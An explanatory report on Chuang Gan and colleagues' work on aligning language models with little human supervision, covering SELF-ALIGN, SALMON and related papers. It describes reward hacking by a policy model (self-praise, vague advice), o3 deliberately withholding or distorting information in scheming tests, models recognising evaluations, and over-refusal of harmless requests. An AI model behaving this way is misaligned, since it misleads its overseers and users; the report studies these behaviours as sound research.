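# Chuang Gan's work on aligning language models with little human supervision

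## Who Chuang Gan is, and how assistants were trained before 2023

Chuang Gan is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He works mainly on computer vision, robotics and embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated world. In 2023 and 2024 he also co-wrote four papers on aligning language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In these papers, alignment means training such a model further so that it gives the helpful, honest and harmless answers people want from an assistant. At the time, companies did this with tens of thousands of examples and judgements from human labelers. Gan and his co-authors looked for ways to use far fewer of them, or to get more out of the ones they had.

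### Career and authorship

According to his homepage, Gan earned his doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing under Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, then worked as a postdoc at MIT with Antonio Torralba, Daniela Rus and Josh Tenenbaum. He then joined the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint research centre founded in 2017, and in 2023 he became an assistant professor at UMass Amherst. The papers from 2023 and 2024 list both the lab and UMass Amherst as his affiliations.

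It is unclear whether he still has a post at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The lab's undated profile, *Chuang Gan*, lists him as a principal research staff member, but a UMass Amherst news item, *Chuang Gan Receives NSF CAREER Award to Advance Embodied AI Research*, describes that job as a former one. On April 29, 2026, the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing (2026) and IBM announced that the lab had been renamed the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and that quantum computing had been added to its work on AI.

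Alignment is a small part of Gan's work. His page on the bibliography site dblp, *Chuang Gan*, listed 172 conference papers by early 2025, though a few on data storage appear to be by someone else with the same name. Most of the recent ones concern vision, robots and simulated worlds. Typical projects are ThreeDWorld, a physics simulator for training and testing agents, and RoboGen, which generates practice tasks for robots in simulation. The $599,814 award from the National Science Foundation is also for research on "embodied general intelligence". But Gan has long been interested in working with few labels. In 2016 he was first author of a paper on "labor-free" learning of video concepts from web images and videos.

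He has also continued to do some work on language models. The *Chuang Gan* author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, lists two papers from 2026 on reasoning and efficiency, one about holding a model's reasoning to a set length and the other about preparing models for reinforcement learning. The dblp record also has a 2024 preprint on combining several reward models in training from human feedback, which is closer to the subject of this report.

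The ideas in the four alignment papers belong to a group, and the most constant name in it is Zhiqing Sun, then at Carnegie Mellon University. Sun is the lead or joint lead author of all four:

- Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, introduced SELF-ALIGN, which trains an assistant from sixteen written principles. Gan is the last of eight authors, the place that usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work.
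- Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, built a reward model that follows written principles. The same eight people wrote it, again with Gan last. Sun did the work as an intern at the MIT-IBM lab.
- Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, presented LLaVA-RLHF, a model that answers questions about images and learns from a reward model with access to facts about them. Three first authors share the lead, in an order they settled by rolling dice. Gan is seventh of twelve and one of six equal advisers.
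- Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used human supervision on easy mathematics problems to improve a model on hard ones. Gan, Yiming Yang and Sean Welleck are equal senior authors.

Seven to twelve people wrote each of these papers, so any views in them on where AI is heading are joint, and an outsider cannot tell how much of them is Gan's. Talks, interviews or signed statements in which Gan gives his own views on AI risk, alignment or governance are hard to find.

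### The standard recipe

The group wanted to shorten a training method that had taken its usual form by 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described OpenAI's InstructGPT model. ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, is closely related to InstructGPT. The method starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A base model contains a lot of information but has no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Making the model bigger does not fix this by itself, and the output can also be false or toxic.

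The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. OpenAI collected prompts from its labelers and customers, and had labelers write the answers they would want to see. It then trained GPT-3, its base model, to reproduce those answers. Training stopped helping after a single pass through the data by the usual measure, which is how well the model predicts human-written answers it has not seen. Yet further passes still improved the ratings people gave to the model's own answers. Predicting a reference answer word for word is evidently a different skill from writing an answer people like, and the remaining stages train the model to do the latter.

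For this the labelers stop writing and start comparing. They see several answers to the same prompt and rank them, and every ranking breaks down into pairs: four ranked answers give six. From the pairs, developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Its training minimises the following loss, which Sun and colleagues give in slightly different notation in the SALMON paper:

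$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbf{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred (the winner), and $y_l$ is the other answer (the loser). $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$. $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the labelers' comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula uses the difference between two scores to predict how likely a person is to prefer one answer, an idea from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons.

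If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the answer the human chose scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

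Pairs from one ranking also overlap heavily in content, so the number of pairs overstates how much information is in a dataset. When OpenAI shuffled all its pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

In the last stage the assistant itself, which the literature calls the policy model, learns by reinforcement learning. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (OpenAI used one named PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this loop. The loss to minimise is

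$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\phi^{RL}) = -\,\mathbf{E}_{x\in \mathcal{D}_{RL},\; y\sim \pi^{RL}(y|x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\cdot \mathbb{D}_{KL}\big(\pi_\phi^{RL}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^{INIT}(y|x)\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}_{RL}$ is a set of prompts without answers. $\pi_\phi^{RL}$ is the policy in training, with weights $\phi$, and $\pi^{RL}(y|x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi^{INIT}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero when they are the same. $\beta$ sets how heavily this change is penalized. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made some answer a thousand times more likely. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty for that answer is 0.69 points of reward.

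The penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates human judgement. It learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy trained to score well will drift towards answers unlike any in that set, where the scores may be wrong. If the score rises but the answers get no better, this is called reward hacking. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't correct the reward model, so the larger developers also kept buying new comparisons of their newest model's answers. Sun and colleagues report that one earlier team found that reward models and policies needed weekly updates, and that Meta gathered new preferences weekly for LLaMA-2-Chat, an assistant from 2023.

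The method worked so well that OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### What the labels cost

In arguing for SELF-ALIGN, Sun and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT used 77,000 annotations. Their SALMON paper lists 12,725 written demonstrations and 33,207 preference annotations, or about 46,000 in total. The other 31,000 or so match the number of prompts in OpenAI's reinforcement-learning stage, which needed no human labels because a reward model scored the answers. Including those prompts makes the total too high, but it also undercounts the preference work, because the 33,207 are prompts and a labeler ranked several answers for each. Tens of thousands of items is a fair rough estimate of the human work involved.

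The numbers then grew. LLaMA-2-Chat took 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference annotations, by the count in the SALMON paper.

A single comparison can be cheap. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for the 10,000 human preferences used to train LLaVA-RLHF, or thirty cents each. At that price, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost around $425,000, which is modest for a company of that size but prohibitive for most university groups. Prices vary by task, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that cost limited academic researchers more than the leading developers. Writing a good demonstration also takes longer than choosing between two responses.

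The SELF-ALIGN paper also lists unreliable, inconsistent and biased labels among the drawbacks of human annotation. OpenAI screened the labelers for InstructGPT, and they still agreed with one another in only roughly 72 to 77 percent of cases. A reward model trained on such data learns from the disagreements as well as the shared preferences, and buying more labels of the same kind does not make the labelers more consistent.

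By early 2023, a popular way to avoid the expense of human labelling was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Alpaca learned from 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, and Vicuna from about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Both became capable chatbots at little cost. But OpenAI had aligned the teacher models with human feedback, and Sun and colleagues point out that the smaller models inherit this dependence on human work. Distillation is also a poor option for the developer of the strongest model, who has no better assistant to copy.

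Anthropic tried a different approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares answers using written rules. This removed the need for human labels for harmful content, but the model doing the criticising had itself been trained on human feedback. The SELF-ALIGN paper has "from scratch" in its title because its method was meant to start from a base model, without a large set of human labels or an assistant already trained on one.

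### When people cannot judge the answer

So far, the problem has been the cost of labels that people are able to give. The papers also raise the concern that the standard recipe depends on a person being able to either show the right answer or recognise it. People can do this for a letter of complaint, but they may not be able to for a long proof or a novel piece of science, and then paying for more labels only produces more guesses. Supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge is the problem of scalable oversight.

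Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people could still evaluate the models of the day but might not be able to evaluate later ones. They feared that a system trained on human approval would learn to please its judges at the expense of accuracy. This could happen because neither of the formulas above measures whether an answer is true. The reward model learns which answer the labeler chose, and if labelers regularly choose a confident mistake over a hesitant correct answer, the policy will learn to produce confident mistakes. In the easy-to-hard paper, Sun and colleagues add that demonstrations have the same limit, because people cannot always supply them for tasks beyond their expertise.

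The two worries, the cost of labels and the limits of human judgement, call for different evidence, though "less human supervision" sounds like an answer to both. A method that saves labels can be tested on everyday questions, where people can still check whether the cheaper assistant is as good as the expensive one. To test whether a method helps where human judgement fails, researchers have to withhold human labels on hard tasks and then compare the results with answers known to be right. Saving labels may also do nothing for oversight. Replacing the labelers' verdicts with the model's own cuts costs immediately, but the verdicts on hard questions are only as good as the model that gives them.

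The papers emphasize different concerns. The case for SELF-ALIGN is almost entirely about the cost and quality of annotations, while the easy-to-hard paper focuses on oversight from its first page. SALMON cites both concerns. LLaVA-RLHF keeps the human comparisons and tries to get more use out of one batch of them.

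## May 2023: an assistant trained from sixteen written principles

SELF-ALIGN was the group's attempt to make an assistant with almost no human labels. Sun and colleagues wrote sixteen principles on how an assistant should answer and put them in a base model's prompt, along with five worked examples to imitate. The model then answered several hundred thousand questions it had generated itself, and the researchers trained it on those answers. By their count, people wrote fewer than 300 lines for the whole process: 195 seed prompts, the sixteen principles and the five examples.

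The method works because a base model can already act like a reasonable assistant if a long enough prompt shows it how. Without the prompt, it just continues text. SELF-ALIGN trains the model to act like an assistant by default. The training can't add knowledge, since every answer comes from the model itself, and any mistakes that get past the filters end up in the training data.

### The four stages

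The process starts with questions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) had shown how to generate large numbers of them with a model. Wang, Kordi and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand. Their program prompts the model with eight instructions at a time to produce new ones, and keeps those that don't overlap too much with the instructions it already has. Sun and colleagues reused the 175 tasks and generated 267,597 prompts with LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta.

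They also wanted questions that a model can't answer or may answer with wrong facts. They listed 20 types, such as questions about future events, real-time information or the law, and wrote one example of each. LLaMA generated topics for each type and then questions on those topics, which added another 99,121 prompts.

In the second stage, LLaMA answers the questions with the principles and exemplars in its prompt. Some principles concern harm. Under number 1 (ethical), the assistant should steer users away from illegal or immoral topics. Others, such as 7 (candor), 9 (static) and 12 (dated knowledge), concern the limits of the assistant's knowledge. Several describe a good answer, including 5 (reasoning) and 13 (step-by-step). Number 15 (creative) lists things the assistant can write, such as poems and programs.

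One of the five exemplars, which the researchers wrote in full for the model to imitate, answers the question "who is the president of the US in 2025". In an opening passage called "internal thoughts", the assistant notes that the question is about 2025 and its knowledge ends in 2021, so rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge) apply. It then answers that its knowledge stops in September 2021, when Joe Biden was president, and that it can't predict the president in 2025, and it suggests checking a current source. When a new question follows the exemplars, such as who will win the 2028 election, the model continues the pattern by writing its own thoughts, naming the rules that seem to fit, and answering.

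The third stage, "principle engraving", is supervised fine-tuning on these answers. The researchers delete the principles, the exemplars and the internal thoughts, so for the 2025 question a training pair would hold only the question and the answer about September 2021. In symbols, let $P$ be the principles and exemplars, $x$ a question, $t$ the internal thoughts and $y$ the answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbf{E}_{x,\;(t,y)\sim \pi^{BASE}(\cdot|P,x)}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y|x)\big]$$

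The base model $\pi^{BASE}$ generates $t$ and $y$ from both $P$ and $x$. The model in training, $\pi_\phi$, is trained to produce the same $y$ from only $x$ and a short fixed introduction. After filtering, 258,878 pairs remained, about 71 percent of the prompts. Sun and colleagues report that the trained model did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA given the full prompt.

But the model's answers were often too short, and sometimes it recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. So the researchers added a fourth stage, "verbose cloning". They gave the engraved model a prompt describing an assistant that writes long, thorough answers, collected 358,777 answers from it, and trained the original LLaMA on those to produce Dromedary.

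### Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI

SELF-ALIGN combines ideas from two methods published a few months earlier. In one, Self-Instruct, the model writes both the questions and the answers it is trained on, with no rules for how it should behave. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 of the items GPT-3 had generated, 92 percent described a valid task but only 58 percent had an acceptable answer. Training GPT-3 on this flawed data still raised its score for overlap with reference answers on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Before this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when it should, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like.

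Constitutional AI uses written rules, but applies them after the model has answered. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it might recommend an app. A program then picked one of sixteen principles at random and asked the model to criticise its answer using that principle and rewrite it, in this case to advise against the intrusion. After four rounds per prompt, the researchers trained a base model on the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles. The researchers used its choices instead of human labels for harm when training the reward model, but kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

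| | Self-Instruct | Constitutional AI | SELF-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | GPT-3, from 175 seed tasks | Crowdworkers, plus a model for some of the harmful ones | LLaMA-65B, from 195 seed prompts |
| Who writes the answers | GPT-3, a base model | An assistant trained with RLHF | LLaMA-65B, a base model |
| When rules apply | Never | After a first answer, to criticise it; later, to compare answers | Before the answer |
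| How a rule is chosen | – | At random | By the model, to suit the question |

Because the model chooses the rules first, it never has to criticise its own work, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is why they could do without RLHF. But the model can choose only among rules in its prompt, so all of them have to fit there. LLaMA could handle 2,048 tokens (word pieces) at a time, counting both prompt and answer, and the rules and exemplars took up about 1,800. To save space, the researchers called the assistant Watson at this stage, because "Dromedary" uses more tokens. Constitutional AI needs only one principle in the prompt at a time, so its list can be much longer, and Anthropic's Claude had at least 58 rules in 2023.

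### How far "from scratch" is true

Unlike the distilled models Alpaca and Vicuna, Dromedary learned from answers that its own base model had written, so the claim in the paper's title largely holds, with small exceptions. The researchers also trained Dromedary on a modified set of 910 question-and-answer pairs from the Vicuna project to teach it its own identity, and the count of 300 lines leaves these out. The 175 seed tasks came from Wang's group. Several exemplars open with "As an AI language model", a phrase that Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT's output, also uses when it declines a question. The researchers knew what a modern assistant sounded like, and some of that style seems to have reached Dromedary through the examples they wrote. This is still far less human supervision than the tens of thousands of human labels behind InstructGPT.

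### Dromedary's results

On the HHH test, a model sees a question with two answers and has to pick the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The scores are fractions of correct choices:

| | LLaMA-65B | Alpaca-65B | Dromedary before verbose cloning | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
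| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Nearly all of Dromedary's gain over LLaMA is in harmlessness. Its honesty score hardly changed, although several of the principles concern honesty. The test has only about 200 questions, so the gap between Dromedary's 0.83 and ChatGPT's 0.87 is about eight questions.

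TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the models wrote their own answers, 61% of Dromedary's were both truthful and informative, compared with 53% for LLaMA-65B, 59% for Text-Davinci-003 and 84% for Vicuna. In total, 72% of Dromedary's answers were truthful, so about 11% were truthful but uninformative. Vicuna is a fifth of Dromedary's size, so on this test copying ChatGPT worked much better than aligning a model from scratch.

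Sun and colleagues also report a record accuracy of 69 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, higher than GPT-4's. But they changed the usual method by asking Dromedary whether each option was true or false and ranking the options by its replies, and they took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's report. GPT-4 might also have done better with the new ranking, so the result isn't good evidence that Dromedary was the more truthful model.

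When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, Dromedary beat Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 and lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It was relatively strong in mathematics and coding and weak in writing and roleplay. The paper prints the first question from each category, and Dromedary's answers vary in quality. It correctly calculated that $5x^3 - 2x + 3$ is 39 when $x = 2$, which LLaMA, Alpaca, Text-Davinci-003 and Vicuna all got wrong. But when asked for a program to count how often "a specific word" occurs in a file, it wrote one that counts the word "specific".

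Verbose cloning, which trained the model to give fuller answers, raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 0.57 to 0.61 but lowered the overall HHH score from 0.85 to 0.83. Gan and his coauthors call this loss a "verbose tax". They don't know why the training made the model slightly worse at judging which of two answers is more trustworthy. A later version, Dromedary-2, omitted this stage.

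### Did the principles do the work?

The results show that the whole procedure improved LLaMA, but not how much the sixteen principles contributed, because Sun and colleagues never removed any of them to see what would change. They list that experiment as future work. The most useful comparison would have been LLaMA-65B trained on its own answers with no principles in the prompt. Self-Instruct had already shown that a base model can improve a great deal from its own answers without any rules, and Dromedary could have learned much of its manner from the five exemplars alone. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in Constitutional AI and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. However, their principles overlapped heavily, while those in SELF-ALIGN cover quite different things.

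The authors also left human evaluation for later. GPT-4 and other automatic scorers judged everything Dromedary wrote, while Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 comparisons from crowdworkers to test their models. The lack of human evaluation is a serious gap in a paper about aligning a model with what people want.

The paper acknowledges that Dromedary sometimes breaks its own rules and gives two examples. In one training exemplar, a user asks who Zhiqing Sun is, and the assistant replies that it does not have information about everyone in the world. Asked the same question after training, Dromedary invented a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Another exemplar shows the assistant admitting that it has no live weather data. Asked about today's weather in New York, Dromedary gave the city's population and land area.

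In both cases it failed on a question almost identical to one in the prompt that had guided its training answers. Principle 8 (knowledge recitation) may be part of the reason. It requires the assistant to recite what it knows about any entity in a source such as Wikipedia, which can conflict with admitting ignorance, and the model invoked it more for the adversarial questions than for the ordinary ones. Some of the adversarial questions did have answers in an encyclopedia, but many were meant to teach the model when to hold back. Deleting the internal thoughts may also have hurt, because Dromedary was trained on the answers without the reasons for choosing one rule over another.

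### Rule-guided training since then

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trains its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. As SELF-ALIGN does with its principles, OpenAI puts the text of its safety policy in the prompt, collects the model's reasoning and answer, and then removes the policy. But OpenAI keeps the reasoning, which refers to the policy, in the training data. In the notation above, the model learns to produce $t$ and $y$, whereas Dromedary learned only $y$. OpenAI also includes only the parts of the policy relevant to the conversation, so the rules needn't all fit in the prompt at once. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that is given the policy. People label neither the reasoning nor the answers, but the starting model has already been trained to be helpful.

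Later tests of the approach are encouraging but mixed. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, taught the o3 model a short written specification against deceiving people. The rate at which o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. On conversations closer to ordinary use, anti-scheming training reduced deception by much less, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which could explain part of the improvement.

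A model's earlier behavior can survive this kind of training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six smaller models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, and in those cases their internal states stayed closer to those of the original models. Sampling eight answers and choosing the one furthest from the original model cut the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35 percent on average across three benchmarks. Dromedary's invented professor is consistent with this finding, since the original LLaMA had also made one up, at a different university.

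Other researchers have gone further in removing people from the process. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), describes Self-Alignment Optimization, in which a model plays thousands of personas, writes a question as each one, answers it twice, picks the better answer and then learns from these choices. The paper was published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model, improved from 51.1 to 69.2 percent on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, with a correction for length.

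Gemma was already an assistant, so this isn't alignment from scratch, and any human feedback its developers used may still have shaped its choices. But Yin and colleagues did run the kind of test that is missing for SELF-ALIGN. Removing any one of the four judging criteria from the prompt lowered the win rate from 74.0 percent to 72.7 at worst. Replacing Gemma with a weaker judge, Llama-3-8B, lowered it to 34.4 percent, below Gemma's starting rate. So any single criterion mattered far less than the ability of the model applying it. However, they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their criteria guided how the model judged answers, not how it wrote them, so the result doesn't establish what effect Dromedary's principles had.

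### Who should write the principles

Sun and colleagues brainstormed their sixteen principles themselves, borrowing from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. In a footnote that closely follows one by Bai and colleagues, they wrote that a wider set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles in future, and that such a short text with so much influence deserves careful study. They also doubted that any one set would suit every community, and hoped that a short written list would at least give outsiders something definite to argue about. This is an advantage over a large set of preference labels, which is too large to read through and dispute.

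The best-known text of this kind is now Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*. By Willison's count in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it runs to more than 35,000 tokens, around twenty times the length of SELF-ALIGN's rules and exemplars together. It is the company's "final authority" on how its Claude models should behave, though Anthropic acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses it to write training data for later models, including rankings of possible answers and answers that fit the constitution's values. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models among the constitution's authors and thank reviewers from outside the company. That is a broader group than the eight researchers behind SELF-ALIGN, but the document still describes what Anthropic wants from its own product.

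## Late 2023: reward models guided by written principles and by facts

SELF-ALIGN had no reward model and trained Dromedary only to imitate a fixed set of answers. The group now wanted to add reinforcement learning without the human comparisons it usually needs. Constitutional AI had avoided these comparisons only for harm, and with an assistant already trained by RLHF. Sun and colleagues presented the SALMON paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. In it, they asked whether AI feedback could "fully replace" human feedback for a model aligned from scratch, on helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. They concluded that it could, and called their result a "definitive confirmation".

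SALMON's main change is to give the reward model a list of judging principles along with the prompt and the answer. The same answer can score well under one list and badly under another, so a developer can change what the model rewards by editing the list. In Constitutional AI, the principles guide the labelling of pairs of answers but aren't part of the reward model's input, so the same change requires new labels and retraining.

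### How the model makes its own labels

The labels start from 9,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations by volunteers. An assistant trained with SELF-ALIGN writes two answers to each prompt, and then the same assistant acts as judge. It reads the prompt, both answers and one principle, and the program measures how probable "A" and "B" are as its next word. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the program repeats the comparison with the answers swapped and averages the two results. Written out, the score for principle $p$ is

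$$s_p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P_p(A\,|\,A\text{ first})}{P_p(B\,|\,A\text{ first})} + \log\frac{P_p(A\,|\,B\text{ first})}{P_p(B\,|\,B\text{ first})}\right]$$

where $P_p(A\,|\,A\text{ first})$ is the probability that the judge picks answer A when A comes first. A positive score favours A. Suppose that under "concise" the judge gives A a 60 percent chance when it comes first and 55 percent when it comes second. The two logarithms are 0.41 and 0.20, and the score is 0.3. Suppose "honest" favours A more strongly, by 1.2, which corresponds to a 77 percent chance.

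A would win under either principle, so a reward model trained on many pairs like this could get the label right without using the principles. To prevent this, the program picks a random subset of ten principles for each prompt and replaces some with their opposites. Under the opposite of "concise", for example, a response should avoid addressing the task. Reversing a principle changes the sign of its score, and the principle with the largest gap in either direction sets the label. With "honest" reversed, the scores in the example are 0.3 and −1.2, so the label becomes B. The reward model learns from this example to score the less honest answer higher when the instructions are to be brief and dishonest.

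An appendix to the paper gives a similar example. Answer A scores 2 for being concise, 3 for being ethical and 6 for being specific, while answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. The largest gap is B's two-point lead on ethics, but the program has reversed "ethical", so that lead counts for A, and A is labeled the preferred answer.

A weakness of this rule is that the label depends on only one of the listed criteria, although the reward model's instructions state that a good response should meet all of them. Training therefore gives the model practice at finding the principle on which two answers differ most, but little at weighing principles against each other. Sun and colleagues list conflicts between principles among the method's unsolved problems.

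During reinforcement learning, the reward model uses a second list of fourteen principles, which overlaps with the first. The program samples three of them at random for each prompt, choosing "consistent reasoning" more often for reasoning problems and "ethical" more often for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

### Three reward hacks and the rules against them

In early runs, the policy model developed three forms of reward hacking. It gave general advice where the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and taught too much, for instance by adding similar examples after solving a maths problem.

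Sun and colleagues added a new principle against each habit to the reward model's instructions, without retraining the model or collecting new human comparisons. Under the principle against self-praise, the AI should "avoid commenting its own response".

They tested this rule on pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people had marked the better answer. For the self-praise test they added a sentence calling the response helpful, accurate and safe, evidently to the worse answer of each pair. The figures are percentages of pairs in which the model agreed with the human choice:

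| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before SALMON training | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| SALMON, helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| SALMON, safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| SALMON, principles against the hacks | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Assistant as judge, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Assistant as judge, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |

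When a sentence of self-praise was added to the worse answer, the written rule raised the reward model's accuracy from 17.3 to 89.8 percent. This was higher than its accuracy without self-praise, because the added sentence now helped the model identify the worse answer. The rule lowered the model's score on ordinary helpfulness by about two points.

But self-praise misled the reward model much less before SALMON training, when the model scored 56.3. Training on the synthetic labels seems to have caused much of the problem that the rule then fixed. Self-praise also easily misled the judge that made those labels, and the reward model may have learned this weakness from them.

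Adding a rule like this takes one sentence, while collecting new comparisons might cost thousands of dollars. But someone has to notice the hack first. Sun and colleagues found all three hacks by reading the model's answers, and they suggest that a language model could look for such patterns in future. An error in a long proof would be harder to spot than self-praise, and could earn high scores for a long time before a reader found it.

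The reward model also has to detect what the rule forbids. Both lists of principles included honesty and accuracy, but the finished assistant still invented facts and made reasoning errors. Sun and colleagues suspect that the reward model was too weak to detect them. Written rules are therefore an easy way to correct habits that both people and models can detect, but they help much less with scalable oversight.

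### Dromedary-2

The assistant trained this way is Dromedary-2, built on Meta's LLaMA-2-70b base model. Its training began with a revised SELF-ALIGN, which used seventeen principles and six exemplars, the sixth taken from the Vicuna project's software. SALMON followed, with fourteen more principles, for the total of 31 given in the paper. Counting the three rules against reward hacking and the principles used only for labelling, the total is closer to forty, which is still only a page or two of text.

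Unlike the first Dromedary, Dromedary-2 learned from questions in existing collections. About 90,000 of its 150,000 prompts were opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and later shared. The researchers discarded ChatGPT's replies.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, Dromedary-2 scored 7.37. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained from the same base model with 1.4 million human comparisons, scored 6.88, and ChatGPT scored 7.94. Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning, so the revised SELF-ALIGN alone roughly matched LLaMA-2-Chat, and SALMON added about half a point. LLaMA-2-Chat did better than Dromedary-2 on AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as judge, beating OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 in 92.7 percent of comparisons to Dromedary-2's 88.3 percent.

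Length probably explains some of SALMON's gain. Sun and colleagues found that their judge sometimes failed to identify the more helpful answer, so they gave longer answers a bonus of up to five points on general questions. An extra 400 tokens add almost two points, which is a large difference on the scale of the preference loss. GPT-4 also tends to favor long answers when used as a judge. In the paper's before-and-after samples, the later answers are mostly longer, and some are also better. For example, when asked for a remainder on division by 4, the model first answered 8, but after reinforcement learning it correctly answered 0. But the researchers describe these samples as cherry-picked, and again left human evaluation for later.

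The evidence of improvement is stronger on TruthfulQA, where the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 75 to 84 percent during reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tested how well the principles could steer a model. They trained three versions of LLaMA-2-70b, one each with principles for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and gave each version the HHH test. Each improved on the quality its principles targeted, but only by 0.02 or 0.03, which is one or two questions in a category of about fifty. In another experiment, they trained LLaMA-2-Chat with no safety principles, hoping to stop it from refusing harmless requests. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, but they did not report how often it refused, so it is unclear whether the training reduced refusals.

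### The human preferences behind the zero

A table in the SALMON paper lists the human supervision behind each assistant, with six demonstrations and no preference annotations for Dromedary-2. Yet according to the section on datasets, the researchers trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF and 160,000 more from Stanford SHP before training it on any synthetic labels. They call the SHP half "synthetic", but those preferences also came from people, through Reddit users' votes on one another's comments.

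The zero is defensible as a count of new labels, since Sun and colleagues collected none. Meta had also mixed public preference data into its reward models. The old labels were free to download, so a university group could repeat the work without hiring annotators.

The paper's question was whether AI feedback can fully replace human feedback. Its results can't settle this, because the reward model was first trained on 160,000 human comparisons, almost five times the number listed for InstructGPT. Settling it would require training the same reward model on synthetic labels alone and then running reinforcement learning with it, an experiment the paper doesn't report.

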